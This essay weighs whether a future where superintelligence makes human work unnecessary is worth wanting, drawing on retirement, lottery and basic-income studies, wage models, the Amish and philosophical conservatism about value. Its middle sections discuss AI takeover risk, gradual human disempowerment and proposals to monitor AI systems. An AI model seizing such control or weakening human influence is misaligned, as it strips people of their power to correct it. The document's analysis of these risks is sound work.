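Even some people who expect AI to go well find a future that needs no human work uninviting. In *Humans Were Never in Control*, Hanania quotes with annoyance the journalist Kelsey Piper, who worries that the economy could grow a hundredfold or more while most people have little to look forward to. She thinks people should be able to build something better with such powerful technology.

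### People who already need not work

Newspaper columnists have drawn bold conclusions from the leisure people already have. A Korea Herald column says that the breakdown Keynes feared has already happened in post-industrial towns, where people lost their self-respect along with their jobs. The Straits Times' *The tragedy of leisure* argues that modern populism comes partly from too much ease. The columnists explain the same political anger in nearly opposite ways, and neither tests the explanation.

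Retirees offer more direct evidence. Bostrom has pointed to them and to young children as people who live well without working. The AI Philosopher, a newsletter that quotes him, objects that retirees have earned their rest and that adults expect children to contribute later, whereas everyone in Bostrom's utopia would be freeloading. But freeloaders take advantage of people who work, and if machines that felt nothing did all the work, nobody would be doing more than their fair share.

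Most people cope well with retirement. The psychologist Mo Wang followed two national samples of American retirees in a 2007 study and found that about 70 percent kept roughly the same level of well-being, while about a quarter felt worse at first and then recovered. Simple comparisons are unreliable because poor health may force some people to retire at a bad time, while healthy people may choose a good one. Aspen Gorry, Devon Gorry and Sita Slavov reduced this problem by using the ages at which Americans become eligible for pensions, which don't depend on a person's health or mood. They found that retirement improved life satisfaction within four years, while many health improvements took four years or more to appear.

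Lotteries come closer to an experiment, because chance decides who wins. David Cesarini and colleagues compared Swedish players who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. For every $100,000 won, winners' yearly earnings fell by only about $1,000. In a later survey of more than 3,000 players, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and Cesarini found that winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, though the effect on their day-to-day happiness was smaller. Most prizes were too small to live on permanently, so these studies are better evidence of how people respond to some extra money than of how they would respond to never needing a job.

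Unemployment looks much worse. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed. The villagers had far more time to read, but they borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging for loans. Men wandered the main street and struggled to say how they had spent the day. Women still had households to run, and their days kept more structure. A 2009 review of hundreds of studies by Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser found psychological problems in 34 percent of unemployed people and 16 percent of people with jobs.

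Poverty and shame explain some of the misery of unemployment. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed long-term unemployed Germans as they reached retirement, and found that their life satisfaction rose substantially. They still had no job, but nobody expected them to have one any more. If that explains the rise, people might feel much better about not working in a world where nobody worked.

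The largest recent American trial of guaranteed income gave people money without taking away their jobs. Eva Vivalt and colleagues at OpenResearch, a non-profit that Altman helped fund, reported the results in 2024. They chose 3,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois and randomly assigned 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month for three years. The other 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison.

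Labour force participation was 2 percentage points lower in the group that received the larger payment, and its members worked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Participants spent more of the freed time on leisure than on any other activity. The researchers found no improvement in job quality and no clear increase in education, though younger participants may have studied a little more. Stress fell and mental health improved in the first year, but these benefits were gone by the second.

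People therefore didn't use the money to remake their lives, as some supporters of basic income had hoped, but they didn't give up work either. They had good reason to keep working, since twelve thousand dollars a year is hard to live on and anyone who left a job for three years would have had to explain the gap to an employer afterwards.

None of these groups has lived in the conditions that superintelligence might bring.

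| Group | Income secure without work | Lasts for life | Others free as well | Human work no longer useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirees | Often | Yes | Mostly people their own age | No |
| Lottery winners | Only with a very large prize | Sometimes | No | No |
| Unemployed people | Rarely | Usually not | No | No |
| OpenResearch recipients | Partly | No, three years | No | No |

The last column shows the most serious gap in the evidence. A retired nurse can look after her grandchildren while their parents work, and a lottery winner can keep his job because his colleagues need him. The evidence suggests that many people can be happy without a job if they have money, respect and company, but we can't tell from it how they would feel if nobody needed their help with anything.

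### Fake jobs and too much meaning

Altman expects people will find new jobs however capable machines become. He imagines a subsistence farmer who would think many jobs today are fake, to show that work can satisfy people even when nobody's survival depends on it. Futurism reported that he used the argument again in October 2025, when he said he was "so willing to bet on human drives being what they are".

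He is right that people can care deeply about things of no practical use, as Bloom's colleague did about his promotion. But the farmer example is about whether a job is necessary for survival, and superintelligence raises the separate question of whether the job needs a person. Nobody would die without hairdressers, but today, if a hairdresser stays home, her customers don't get their hair cut. This is why Mowshowitz expects AI to take most of the new jobs too. He compares refusing to connect oneself to a machine with refusing to own a computer while "the computer and phone are applying for your job."

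Future jobs might come to feel as important as Altman expects, but Suits's vision suggests that this could depend on self-deception. His carpenters felt important once they had convinced themselves that the machines' houses were no good. Jobs that customers really wanted a person to do, such as teaching a choir, wouldn't require this pretence, but there may not be enough of them for everyone.

Cowen expects people to be very busy, at least for the rest of most adults' working lives. In his July 2026 talk he said they would be "drenched in meaning" and exhausted by it, because they would have to rebuild every institution. He is working much harder because of AI. He thinks an 18-year-old has to start learning to use it at once, since someone who waits until 23 will be five years behind.

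Cowen's argument relies on two effects that economists distinguish when pay rises. Richer people can afford more time off, which is the effect Keynes relied on. But each hour off also costs them more in lost earnings, which gives them a reason to work longer. Cowen thinks AI has made the second effect very strong for now. For example, a dog trainer who masters AI early can get well ahead of other trainers.

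Cowen also expects new kinds of work. People would gather data that AI systems don't yet have, take part in medical experiments, and travel abroad to help other countries adopt AI in ways that suit them. They would keep political argument for themselves, even if AI could argue better. He doesn't expect mass unemployment, though he thinks total leisure will eventually rise.

This forecast is reasonable for the years when people with AI can do more than AI can do alone, but it is little guide to what comes after. Once human help no longer improves what machines can do, employers have no reason to pay more for an hour of it, and a worker gives up almost no pay by taking an hour off. The effect that keeps Cowen busy would then disappear, so he and Bostrom could both be right, but about different decades.

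Cowen, who is 64, doubts he will see this "leisure dividend" unless AI extends his life, perhaps to 112. He expects younger people to have years of intense work followed by a very long rest, a more extreme form of the pattern Crafts found in Britain. Someone who spent her twenties and thirties keeping up with each new model might reach that rest at forty, in excellent health, with few hobbies and most of her friends from work.

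## Income, protection and control

Somebody has to pay for the long rest that Cowen foresees. A woman who stops work at forty and spends her summers at a lake with her children needs food and a house even though she no longer earns a wage. She also has to be alive, and the lake has to remain available to her instead of being used to cool a data centre. She needs laws that protect her and her property, and someone with the power to enforce them who wants her life to continue. Altman assumes all of these conditions when he lists families, games and lakes.

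### The risk of takeover

Paul Christiano thinks there is a serious chance that people will lose all of these things at once. He co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that made ChatGPT possible, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Speaking only for himself, he opened three lectures in Toronto in November by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

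He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them, even a president, would have about as much chance as one civilian against the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover, or soon afterwards if the survivors couldn't keep their environment habitable.

Christiano has no model that produces a probability, and he says any figure is a subjective opinion. If companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would expect roughly even odds. He hopes the real chance is much lower because they won't go that fast. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he had estimated in September a 4 percent chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15 percent within three.

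The 15 percent estimate is a careful person's guess, and many researchers think the danger is smaller. But 15 percent is about one chance in seven, and Altman could state flatly that people will go on loving their families only by leaving this possibility out.

### Wages after full automation

People who survive the transition will still need an income. Restrepo is an economist at Yale who sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he worked out what would happen to wages if computers could do every kind of useful work, including physical work through machines they control. He assumes that every task takes a finite amount of computing power, and that the total supply of computing power keeps growing.

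He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. A growing economy must keep doing more bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food. It can grow without expanding supplementary work, which might include crafts, literature and hospitality. Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, because relying on a fixed number of people would limit growth. People may keep some of the supplementary work.

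At that point, an hour of someone's labour is worth only the computing power it saves. Suppose a computer needs 50 units of computing power to do what an accountant does in an hour, and each unit would produce 40 pence of output if the economy used it elsewhere. Nobody will then pay the accountant more than £20 an hour. In general,

wage = A × C

where A is the output that one unit of computing power produces, and C is the computing power needed to replace an hour of the worker's labour in the most demanding task she can do. People in supplementary jobs that computers leave alone earn less than this, since otherwise it would pay to automate them too.

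If computers can profitably do some of every job, total output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the machines' computing power and H is the amount it would take to replace all human workers. Labour's share of income is therefore H/(Q + H). The table shows an invented case in which H is 100 and A is 1.

| Machines' computing power | Output | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
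| 1,000 | 1,100 | 100 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 100 | 1% |

Wages don't fall in this example. But the economy in the bottom row is about fifty times as large as the one in the top row, and workers have gained nothing from the growth.

The situation in the bottom row may be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. Even at the lower estimate, eight billion brains perform about 8 × 10²⁵, so computing power would have to grow some 80,000-fold to match them. But less growth may be needed, because programs can often do a job with far less computation than a brain uses, as a pocket calculator does with long division. People can also earn less from jobs that need less computing power.

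Restrepo also considers how wages would reach this level. If computing power is scarce, firms automate the least demanding tasks first and pay adjusts gradually. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, a translator's pay may drop suddenly when software can do the last task that only she could do.

He nevertheless argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. Suppose some of them moved to a zone without AGI and produced what they used to. In a competitive economy, everyone's labour already goes where it is worth most, so the move couldn't raise total output. Their work must therefore be worth at least as much outside the zone as inside it.

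This argument depends on labour and computing power being the only scarce resources. If land and electricity are scarce too, people who wanted to farm without AGI would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo acknowledges the problem but replies that the combined income from wages and such resources would still rise, since "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But some people rent their land, so the total could rise while a tenant's wages fell, if her landlord's income rose by more.

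Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are much less certain than Restrepo that workers would benefit. Restrepo compares full automation with none, but workers today start from a partly automated economy, and wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. The owners of AI companies might also become powerful enough to pay workers less than their work is worth. But Thompson and colleagues doubt that any amount of computing power could replace athletes, because spectators want to see human struggle. That demand would protect the incomes of some performers, though probably not many.

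### People who own no capital

In Restrepo's model, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computing power. A teacher in Leeds with a pension fund owns a tiny part of many companies, but a farm labourer in Malawi owns none. Someone with no shares or land would depend on a wage that had stopped rising and on whatever other people decided to give her. She might still be better off than today if machines made most goods cheap, but her wage might not cover her rent if an inexpensive program could do everything she can.

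Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. Alaska does something like this with oil. Since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built from oil revenue. In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, the governor vetoed about half the money, and each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,000. The state's supreme court upheld the veto. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who had promised full payments, but the 2025 dividend was $1,000.

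Alaskans could at least vote, and most had other income. Amodei has suggested, while stressing his uncertainty, that AI systems might distribute resources to people based on what the systems judged worth rewarding. *All Watched Over* (2026) objects that this would make the AIs parents and the people their children. Grown children who dislike their parents' terms can usually leave home and get a job, but people in this arrangement would have little chance to do the same.

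Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that in the world of his model "we would not be missed." People in that world would have lost the power to strike as well as most of their share of income.

### Why institutions have served people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues generalised this concern in the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argued that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to take part, so people could lose influence over society if AI took their place, even if no AI rebelled.

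Companies need people as workers and customers. Dean Ball, in *The Silent Consensus*, imagines a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and run its factories better than people could, even with AI to help them. If human managers only slow the company down, competition gives them a strong reason to step aside. This can happen without anyone wanting people in general to lose power. As wages become a smaller share of the economy, ordinary shoppers influence less of it, and companies have more reason to produce for one another and for a few rich owners.

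Governments need people to pay taxes, fight and carry out orders. A government that could tax data centres and use automated police would have less reason to care what its citizens thought. Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democratic government, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and found little evidence that oil was the cause. Norway, whose institutions were already strong when it discovered oil, has stayed democratic.

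Culture has also depended on people to make songs and beliefs and pass them on. People tend to eventually drop a custom that makes everyone who follows it miserable. Machines could produce and spread ideas without this check. In a trivial case, bots on Deezer play machine-made tracks to collect royalties, so no person makes or listens to the music.

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to speed up losses in the others. A company that no longer needs workers can fund politicians who want to cut their benefits, and machine-written news can persuade voters that the cuts are sensible. They consider this process a possible permanent catastrophe because, by the time most people objected, they might no longer be able to reverse it.

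The theory may put too much weight on need. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners and on disabled people who will never work again. But pensioners vote, and the workers who support them expect to grow old themselves. No country has yet supported nearly all its citizens this way with hardly anyone working to fund the payments.

AI could also help people defend themselves. A cleaner might have a legal adviser as good as any her landlord could hire, which would be valuable in a court that still treated her fairly. But good advice about bargaining is less useful to someone with nothing to withhold.

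Some critics think it more likely that a few people would end up with most of the power than that all humans would lose it. The cleaner would have little say either way, but if a few people held power, her prospects would depend on who they were and whether they cared about her. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these gradual scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption while people slowly lose influence. A financial crash or a public revolt could interrupt that progress while voters still had power.

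### Whether humans were ever in control

Hanania rejected the whole complaint in November 2026 in *Humans Were Never in Control*, an essay answering Kelsey Piper's worries about a prosperous future with AI. In the subtitle, he told readers to stop demanding the impossible.

Societies often change in ways that people did not collectively choose and cannot easily reverse. Singapore has spent billions trying to raise its birth rate, which has kept falling, and no electorate ever decided that teenagers should spend their evenings on social media. Anyone who wants humanity to stay in control therefore has to explain when it was in control.

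Ball accepts that nobody controls the world but distinguishes control from what he calls primacy. People are collectively the main actors on Earth, and no other species seriously competes with them for resources. Similarly, nobody controls English, but only its speakers change it, and they would lose something if machines began to change it without them.

Rulers have also depended on large numbers of people, even where those people had no vote. In August 1980, strikers at the Gdańsk shipyard and elsewhere made Poland's communist government accept independent trade unions. The government imposed martial law sixteen months later, but it needed tens of thousands of obedient soldiers and police to do so. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German forces waiting there did not fire on them. A government with automated shipyards and police would have had much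 less to fear from the strikers or the marchers.

Being needed has never been enough on its own to give people a say. Slaveholders needed their slaves, but used violence to make them work. Useful people can withhold their work, which gives them influence if they can organise and if soldiers hesitate to shoot them. Hanania's title is a fair reply to anyone who thinks humanity has been following a plan, but a poor one to Kulveit and colleagues, who worry about losing the limited influence people do have.

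### Limits on superintelligence

Some of the people building AI expect humanity to give up this influence. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recalls someone at a large AI laboratory telling her that the only outcome he could see after superintelligence was permanent rule by an AI, which he hoped would be kind. He didn't want this, but he preferred it to everyone dying. Teslo's evidence is anecdotal, and she had been in San Francisco for only three weeks, but she heard the view often enough to find it alarmingly common. Its critics call it "handoverism".

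The heads of the leading companies publicly reject handing control to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), quotes Amodei as saying that the argument against autocracy applies "word for word" to government by AI. Amodei thinks people should not trade legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency, even if autocrats made better decisions. He also says that using AI to build the next generation of AI may need limits, because the systems could improve faster than people can control or adjust to them.

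Altman's call in November for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people goes further, since it concerns the result as well as the method. Enforcing such a limit would require measuring the gap and stopping any company or country that exceeded the limit. Arms-control treaties have worked partly because inspectors can count missiles. Nobody has an equally good way to measure intelligence, and a company could train a forbidden system in an ordinary-looking data centre.

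Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also wants people to keep control, would use trustworthy AI systems to monitor the rest and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz points out that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to handing over control is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent systems at all.

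He is right that nobody has published a convincing plan, though the proposals are new and people have had little time to develop them. A limit that held would also help with incomes. As long as employers and governments still needed people for something important, those people would have reason to expect fair treatment without relying on anyone's kindness.

### Living like the Amish

Altman's suggestion that many people will choose to live much as before seems to avoid these political problems, because anyone who dislikes the new world could stay out of it. The Amish, a Christian community in North America, are the best working example of staying out this way. Each church district, usually a few dozen families, decides which technologies its members may use, mainly by considering how a device would affect family and community life. Many districts allow a telephone in a shed but not in the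 house, and let members ride in cars but not own them.

The Amish population grew from about 178,000 in 2000 to about 411,000 in 2025, according to the Young Center at Elizabethtown College. At that rate it doubles roughly every 21 years. Amish couples commonly have six or more children, and about 85 percent of young people join the church as adults, so a couple who raised six children would leave about five Amish adults in the next generation. People can evidently turn down powerful technology for generations and still persuade most of their children to do the same.

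But the Amish depend on modern America. They use its hospitals and rely on its police, its army and exemptions from its laws. In 1965 Congress excused self-employed Amish people from Social Security, which they object to because they believe the church should look after its own. In 1972 the Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. In 1982 it refused to excuse an Amish employer from paying Social Security taxes for his workers, and Congress didn't exempt such employers until 1988. The Amish community was too small to force the rest of the country to grant any of these exemptions.

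The Amish also depend on outsiders for income. Farmland is expensive, and in many settlements most men now work in trades such as carpentry and construction, often for non-Amish customers. Some customers will pay extra for an Amish table. But if most buyers mind machine-made furniture as little as readers minded machine-written texts, a robot-made table at a tenth of the price would ruin many workshops.

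An ordinary life from 2025 would be harder to preserve than an Amish one. A few dozen Amish families can do much of what their way of life requires by themselves, including raising a barn and teaching the children. A bank clerk in Manchester can't go on living as she did in 2025 unless banks still employ clerks and customers still want to talk to them. She can refuse to use AI at home, but her job depends on other people's choices, so Altman's remark about choice applies more to her leisure than to her work.

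### A well-kept reserve

A powerful protector could preserve people's ordinary daily lives. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, hunt, fish and bring up their children with almost no outside contact. They can do so partly because they attack visitors and partly because India forbids anyone to come within five nautical miles. When they killed an American missionary in 2018, the Indian authorities left them alone. The islanders govern themselves, but they have no say in the policy that protects them and may not know it exists.

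The Crow lost most of the land that the United States had recognised as theirs, which shows what can happen when the stronger party changes its mind. They lost it because the Americans wanted it, not because of anything they did. The people of North Sentinel Island have kept their land because so far nobody has wanted it enough to take it.

Suppose that in 2040 a superintelligent system, or the few people who command one, keeps an English county just as it was in 2025. The residents have houses, salaries, schools and a clean lake. The bank employs clerks, though a machine could do their work in a second. Patients see a human doctor whom a better AI doctor quietly supervises, so they may be healthier than before. The residents do the same things for the same hours as in 2025, so the county meets both the activity standard and the time standard.

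They elect a council that settles parking disputes and decides when to empty the bins, but their votes cannot change the county's budget or boundaries, or whether the reserve is kept. In 2025 the same people could help vote out a national government. By the control standard, which requires that people have as much say as before over what happens to them, their lives have changed enormously.

Teslo describes the people in such futures as "comfortably maintained inhabitants", and Ball compares them to passengers in a very nice car who have no control over where it is going. Mowshowitz quotes Elon Musk as saying that people will be like pet Labradors. A dog with a devoted owner can have an excellent life, but it has no say if the owner moves to a flat in the city.

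The residents of the county might not notice their position for years. They would find out when they wanted something their protector didn't, such as a road to the next county or an end to the supervision of their doctors. Until then, they would still have everything on Altman's list.

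## Whether an unchanged life is worth wanting

The residents of that imaginary county have kept their jobs, their families and their lake, but it isn't obvious that anyone should envy them. The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it was good. Life in rich countries has changed enormously since 1700, yet few people there would swap places with a villager of that time, if only because far more children now survive. Abolishing elections would be terrible even though it would hardly alter how people spend their days, since voting takes most of them less than an hour a year.

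But people tend to prefer what they are used to, and many villagers might have refused to swap places with us. Anyone who hopes the 2030s will resemble the present therefore has reason to check whether they like the present because it is good or only because they are used to it.

### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to check whether a preference for keeping things as they are is status quo bias, a term they reserve for irrational preferences. They cite a study of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Researchers offered everyone six combinations of reliability and price, including the service they already had. Among customers with the reliable supply, 60.2 percent chose to keep it and only 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group,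 58.3 percent kept their unreliable service and only 5.8 percent chose the service that the first group had.

Bostrom and Ord's example is human intelligence. Suppose someone thinks raising it would be bad, even by a safe and affordable method. The test is to ask her whether lowering it would be good. If she thinks that would be bad too, her answers imply that the present level is better than any level slightly above or below it.

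Someone who thinks that raising or lowering intelligence would make things worse is claiming that the present level is a peak, which would be a surprising coincidence. On a graph of how good the results are at each level of intelligence, nearly every point is on a slope, where a small step in one direction improves the results, and only a few points are peaks. She therefore has to explain why the present level is one of those few. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

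The test shifts the burden of proof but doesn't show that change is always good. Bostrom and Ord agree that it might be pointless to make everyone four inches taller, because nobody would gain much and people would need new clothes and vehicles. Someone can also pass the test by wanting a change in the opposite direction. The philosopher Michael Sandel, for example, opposes genetic enhancement but seems to think parents already have too much influence over their children, so he isn't defending the present level.

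### How much people should need each other

The same test applies to how much people depend on one another. Someone who objects that superintelligence would make people need each other less should ask whether she would like them to need each other more. They would in a country without care homes or state pensions, where daughters had to nurse their fathers and widows had to live with their sons. Some people would welcome that and so pass the test. Most would not, so they have to explain why the amount of dependence in rich countries in 2025 is about right, even though nobody chose it and it resulted partly from pensions and washing machines.

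Evolution gives us little reason to keep human life as it is. Bostrom and Ord accept that natural selection may have found the best size for the human heart, but a taste for sugar that helped people survive when food was scarce now makes them ill. If people evolved to live in small bands whose members constantly needed each other, that would be an argument for more dependence on each other than people had in 2025.

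The difficulty of changing is a better reason to want life to stay as it is. The metric system is probably superior, but the United States may still be right not to adopt it because switching would be so expensive. If people needed each other much less, they would have to rebuild pensions, schools and many of their friendships. Bostrom and Ord reply that this kind of disruption happens once, while the benefits last. That is less comforting to a man of 55, who would live through much of the disruption and have fewer years to enjoy the benefits. Their reply also assumes that the change ends, but people might have to keep adapting to new AI systems.

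Uncertainty alone is not a good reason to avoid change, because the results could be better than expected as well as worse. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. They could not have foreseen poetry or most other benefits. Risk favours the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, people who are no longer needed could permanently lose their influence over governments and companies. This specific loss is the best reason for caution, though it concerns power and not the pleasure of being needed.

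Quigley (2024) also argues, in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, that we become attached to valuable things that are part of our lives, and even to fairly neutral ones, and that breaking those attachments hurts. A woman who has driven her sister to hospital appointments for twenty years may miss the drives when a machine takes over, even if they were dull. That is a good reason to let her keep driving, but a weaker reason to preserve the arrangement for her grandchildren, who will be attached to other things.

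Bostrom and Ord devised a second version, the double reversal test, partly to deal with costs and risks. Adapted to dependence, it might go like this. A disease leaves many old people too weak to shop or cook, so their relatives do much more for them. A town buys household robots, which reduce the burden on relatives to its earlier level. Years later the disease is cured. With the robots still working, old people now need their relatives less than they did before the disease. If nobody would scrap the robots to restore the old level of need, there is a strong case that the town should have bought them even without the disease.

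Few people would probably vote to scrap them. But Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that their simpler test gives a less definite answer when a change is very large, because a wide range of levels is more likely to include an optimum. Superintelligence could bring a change that large by almost eliminating people's need for each other. Someone can consistently want to depend on others a little less than now and still dread not depending on them at all.

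### Keeping things because they exist

Favouring what exists may not always be a mistake. *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) begins with Coca-Cola's 1985 decision to replace its old recipe with one that had done much better in blind tastings. Customers objected because they didn't want to lose the old drink, not because they disliked the taste of the new one. Nebel argues that such preferences can be fully rational if there is a deeper reason behind them, and that people may have this reason only because the thing already exists.

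The socialist political philosopher G. A. Cohen tried to supply such a reason. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. Suppose a village has a plain old church, and an architect offers to replace it with a more beautiful one. Someone who cares only about the total beauty in the village should accept. In Cohen's view, the villagers have a reason to refuse, because they should value this particular church and not just its beauty. They may also value it for a personal connection, such as their parents having married there. Cohen also thought that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything.

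Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that includes Cohen's essay, puts the bias into a formula. If x is the value of the existing thing, y the value of its replacement and Δ(x) the extra weight that x has because it exists, then people should replace it only if

y − x > Δ(x)

Suppose an old church is worth 10, and the villagers give it an extra weight of 3 because it already exists. They should turn down a new church worth 12 but accept one worth 14. The bias is therefore limited, but villagers who turn down the church worth 12 give up 2 units of value. Cohen himself called conservatism "an expensive taste" because of such losses.

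Bader doubts that giving existing things extra value can work. Once the new church is built, it gets extra value too, so the villagers should apparently dread the replacement beforehand and be glad of it, or at least not mind, afterwards. A second problem arises if they can choose between new churches worth 14 and 16. They should build the better one. But if they build the one worth 14 and it gains an extra value of 3 by existing, they should then keep it, because the other is only 2 better. Similarly, a society that settled for a mediocre way of using superintelligence could acquire a reason to keep it.

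Bader suggests treating existing things as having a status that people must respect, rather than as having extra value. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) favours what he calls object-affecting conservatism. Roughly, if the villagers destroy the old church, something bad happens to that church, whereas a church that nobody builds has lost nothing. That would explain why the two cases are not equivalent.

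*Against Conservatism About Value* rejects the whole approach as status quo bias presented as a theory. That suspicion is reasonable about soft drinks, and perhaps about churches, but it is much less convincing about people. Hardly any parents would exchange their daughter for a cleverer and kinder girl, and it would be odd to say they had failed the reversal test. But love is enough to explain their refusal, so the example doesn't show that every valuable thing deserves the same protection.

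### A family, a practice and a way of life

Cohen's argument is strongest against replacing particular family members, which nobody is proposing to do. The more realistic danger is that a machine would teach a boy and keep him company, leaving him and his mother with less to do with each other. Their relationship is itself a particular valuable thing, so the bias Cohen defends gives some reason to preserve it. That bias has limits, however, and a large enough benefit to the boy could outweigh it.

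A practice such as choral singing or human mathematics is harder to protect because it is less clear what would count as keeping it. A choir's members may all change over fifty years without anyone thinking the choir has gone. If mathematics survived only as a hobby for a few hundred people, mathematicians could disagree about whether it was the same practice.

A practice's history may be another reason to keep it. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that people who judge actions only by their results can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting historical significance as valuable in itself. On that view, a centuries-old tradition has a much stronger claim to protection than a hobby that began last year.

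A whole way of life is the hardest thing to defend on these grounds, because Cohen's bias covers only the valuable parts of it. Life in rich countries in 2025 includes Sunday lunches and amateur football, but also dementia and loneliness. A villager in 1700 could have used Cohen's argument to defend the local festivals, but not the deaths of a third of the children. The argument supports keeping some parts of a life, which people would have to pick out, but not keeping the whole life unchanged.

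Cohen's bias toward existing valuable things has an awkward result when change is inevitable. As Bader reads Cohen, the bias applies equally to anything, present or future, that will exist whatever we choose. If one valuable thing is bound to replace another, the bias favors both, so it gives us no reason to regret losing the first. That can't fully account for the Crow. Their chief, Plenty Coups, had good reason to mourn their old life even though he couldn't have saved it. His personal connection to that life explains his grief better than the general value of existing things does.

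### Why a good future might be strange

Some writers think a future much like the present would be a serious disappointment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent more than two decades warning that superintelligence could kill everyone, argued in his 2009 essay "Eutopia is Scary" that a much better world would probably frighten us. ("Eutopia" means a good place, as distinct from an imaginary one.) He imagined that Benjamin Franklin, if brought to the present, might well agree that life had improved since the eighteenth century but would also find much of it shocking.

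Franklin would find all the activities on Altman's list in today's world, and they might not calm him much. The example is a good reason not to reject a future merely because it seems alien. But Franklin would also have been frightened by a world that had become worse, so the example doesn't show that an alien future will be good.

In his 2021 essay "Actually possible: thoughts on Utopia", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed why good futures are so hard to want. He distinguished concrete utopias, which are roughly the world we know with its problems fixed, from sublime ones, which are better in ways we can't yet understand. Concrete utopias can sound bland, and sublime ones are hard to picture. Carlsmith thinks people can get some hint of how good life could be from their best moments. Someone who remembers an evening when she felt completely awake and at home with her friends, for example,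 has at least some idea of what she might be missing on other days.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse made a more systematic argument in "No Easy Eutopia" (2025), which describes a "common-sense utopia" where people are happy, free and safe, wars have ended and nature has recovered. They argued that even this world could fall far short of the best that people could achieve, because one serious moral mistake might lose most of the value. Its citizens might mistreat digital minds without realising that those minds could suffer. Or they might leave almost all the resources of space unused, an enormous loss if those resources could have supported many more good lives.

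Their conclusion depends partly on how the different aspects of a good future combine. Suppose that a society scores between 0 and 1 on each of six, with 0.9 on five of them and 0.1 on the last. If we take the average, it achieves about 77 percent of the best possible result. If we multiply the scores, we get

0.9⁵ × 0.1 ≈ 0.06

or only 6 percent. Multiplying makes sense for some things. A society with superb art and medicine that tortured most of its inhabitants would not be three-quarters of the way to perfection. It makes less sense for others, because a happy town with poor music is still mostly a happy town.

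Even if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, people in the common-sense utopia could have wonderful lives. They would have much of what they had hoped for, while missing most of what was possible. Stopping at an unchanged life would be worse than stopping at that utopia, since it would also keep today's diseases and poverty. Pausing there could still be good if it gave people time to find their mistakes and they remained free to move on.

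### Something to look forward to

Kelsey Piper is dissatisfied with the futures on offer for a different reason. Her autumn 2026 essay, "What happens if we build it and nobody dies?", plays on the title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the passage that Hanania quotes, she wants a world that people are "actively eager to live in", not one to which they are "unhappily resigned". She doesn't ask for the present to continue.

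Piper is right that enormous growth would not guarantee this. Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's size, is a poor guide to which of two possible futures is better. Someone about to be assigned a random life in a given year should nearly always hope for a country with a high GDP, and should usually prefer a later decade to an earlier one. But between two possible versions of 2046, we should often hope for the one where GDP had grown more slowly.

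GDP can be a poor guide to prosperity because people have different tastes and divide their spending differently as they get richer. A family that becomes ten times richer doesn't buy ten times as much bread, so how much it gains depends heavily on what else there is to buy. A future where AI mostly produces films could have a higher GDP than one where it mostly cures diseases, but a man with Parkinson's disease would prefer the one with the cures.

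Carlsmith's distinction suggests a reply to Piper. A future may seem to hold little for most people because nobody can describe the best things in it, just as the tribe of Australopithecus couldn't have looked forward to poetry. This reply works against vague gloom, but less well against someone like Grace, who named particular things she expects to lose, such as friendships in which people can be useful to each other. She would have to take a great deal on trust to believe that unimaginable goods will make up for them. Hanania's complaint that people were never in control doesn't help either, because a future can be unappealing whether or not anyone could have prevented it.

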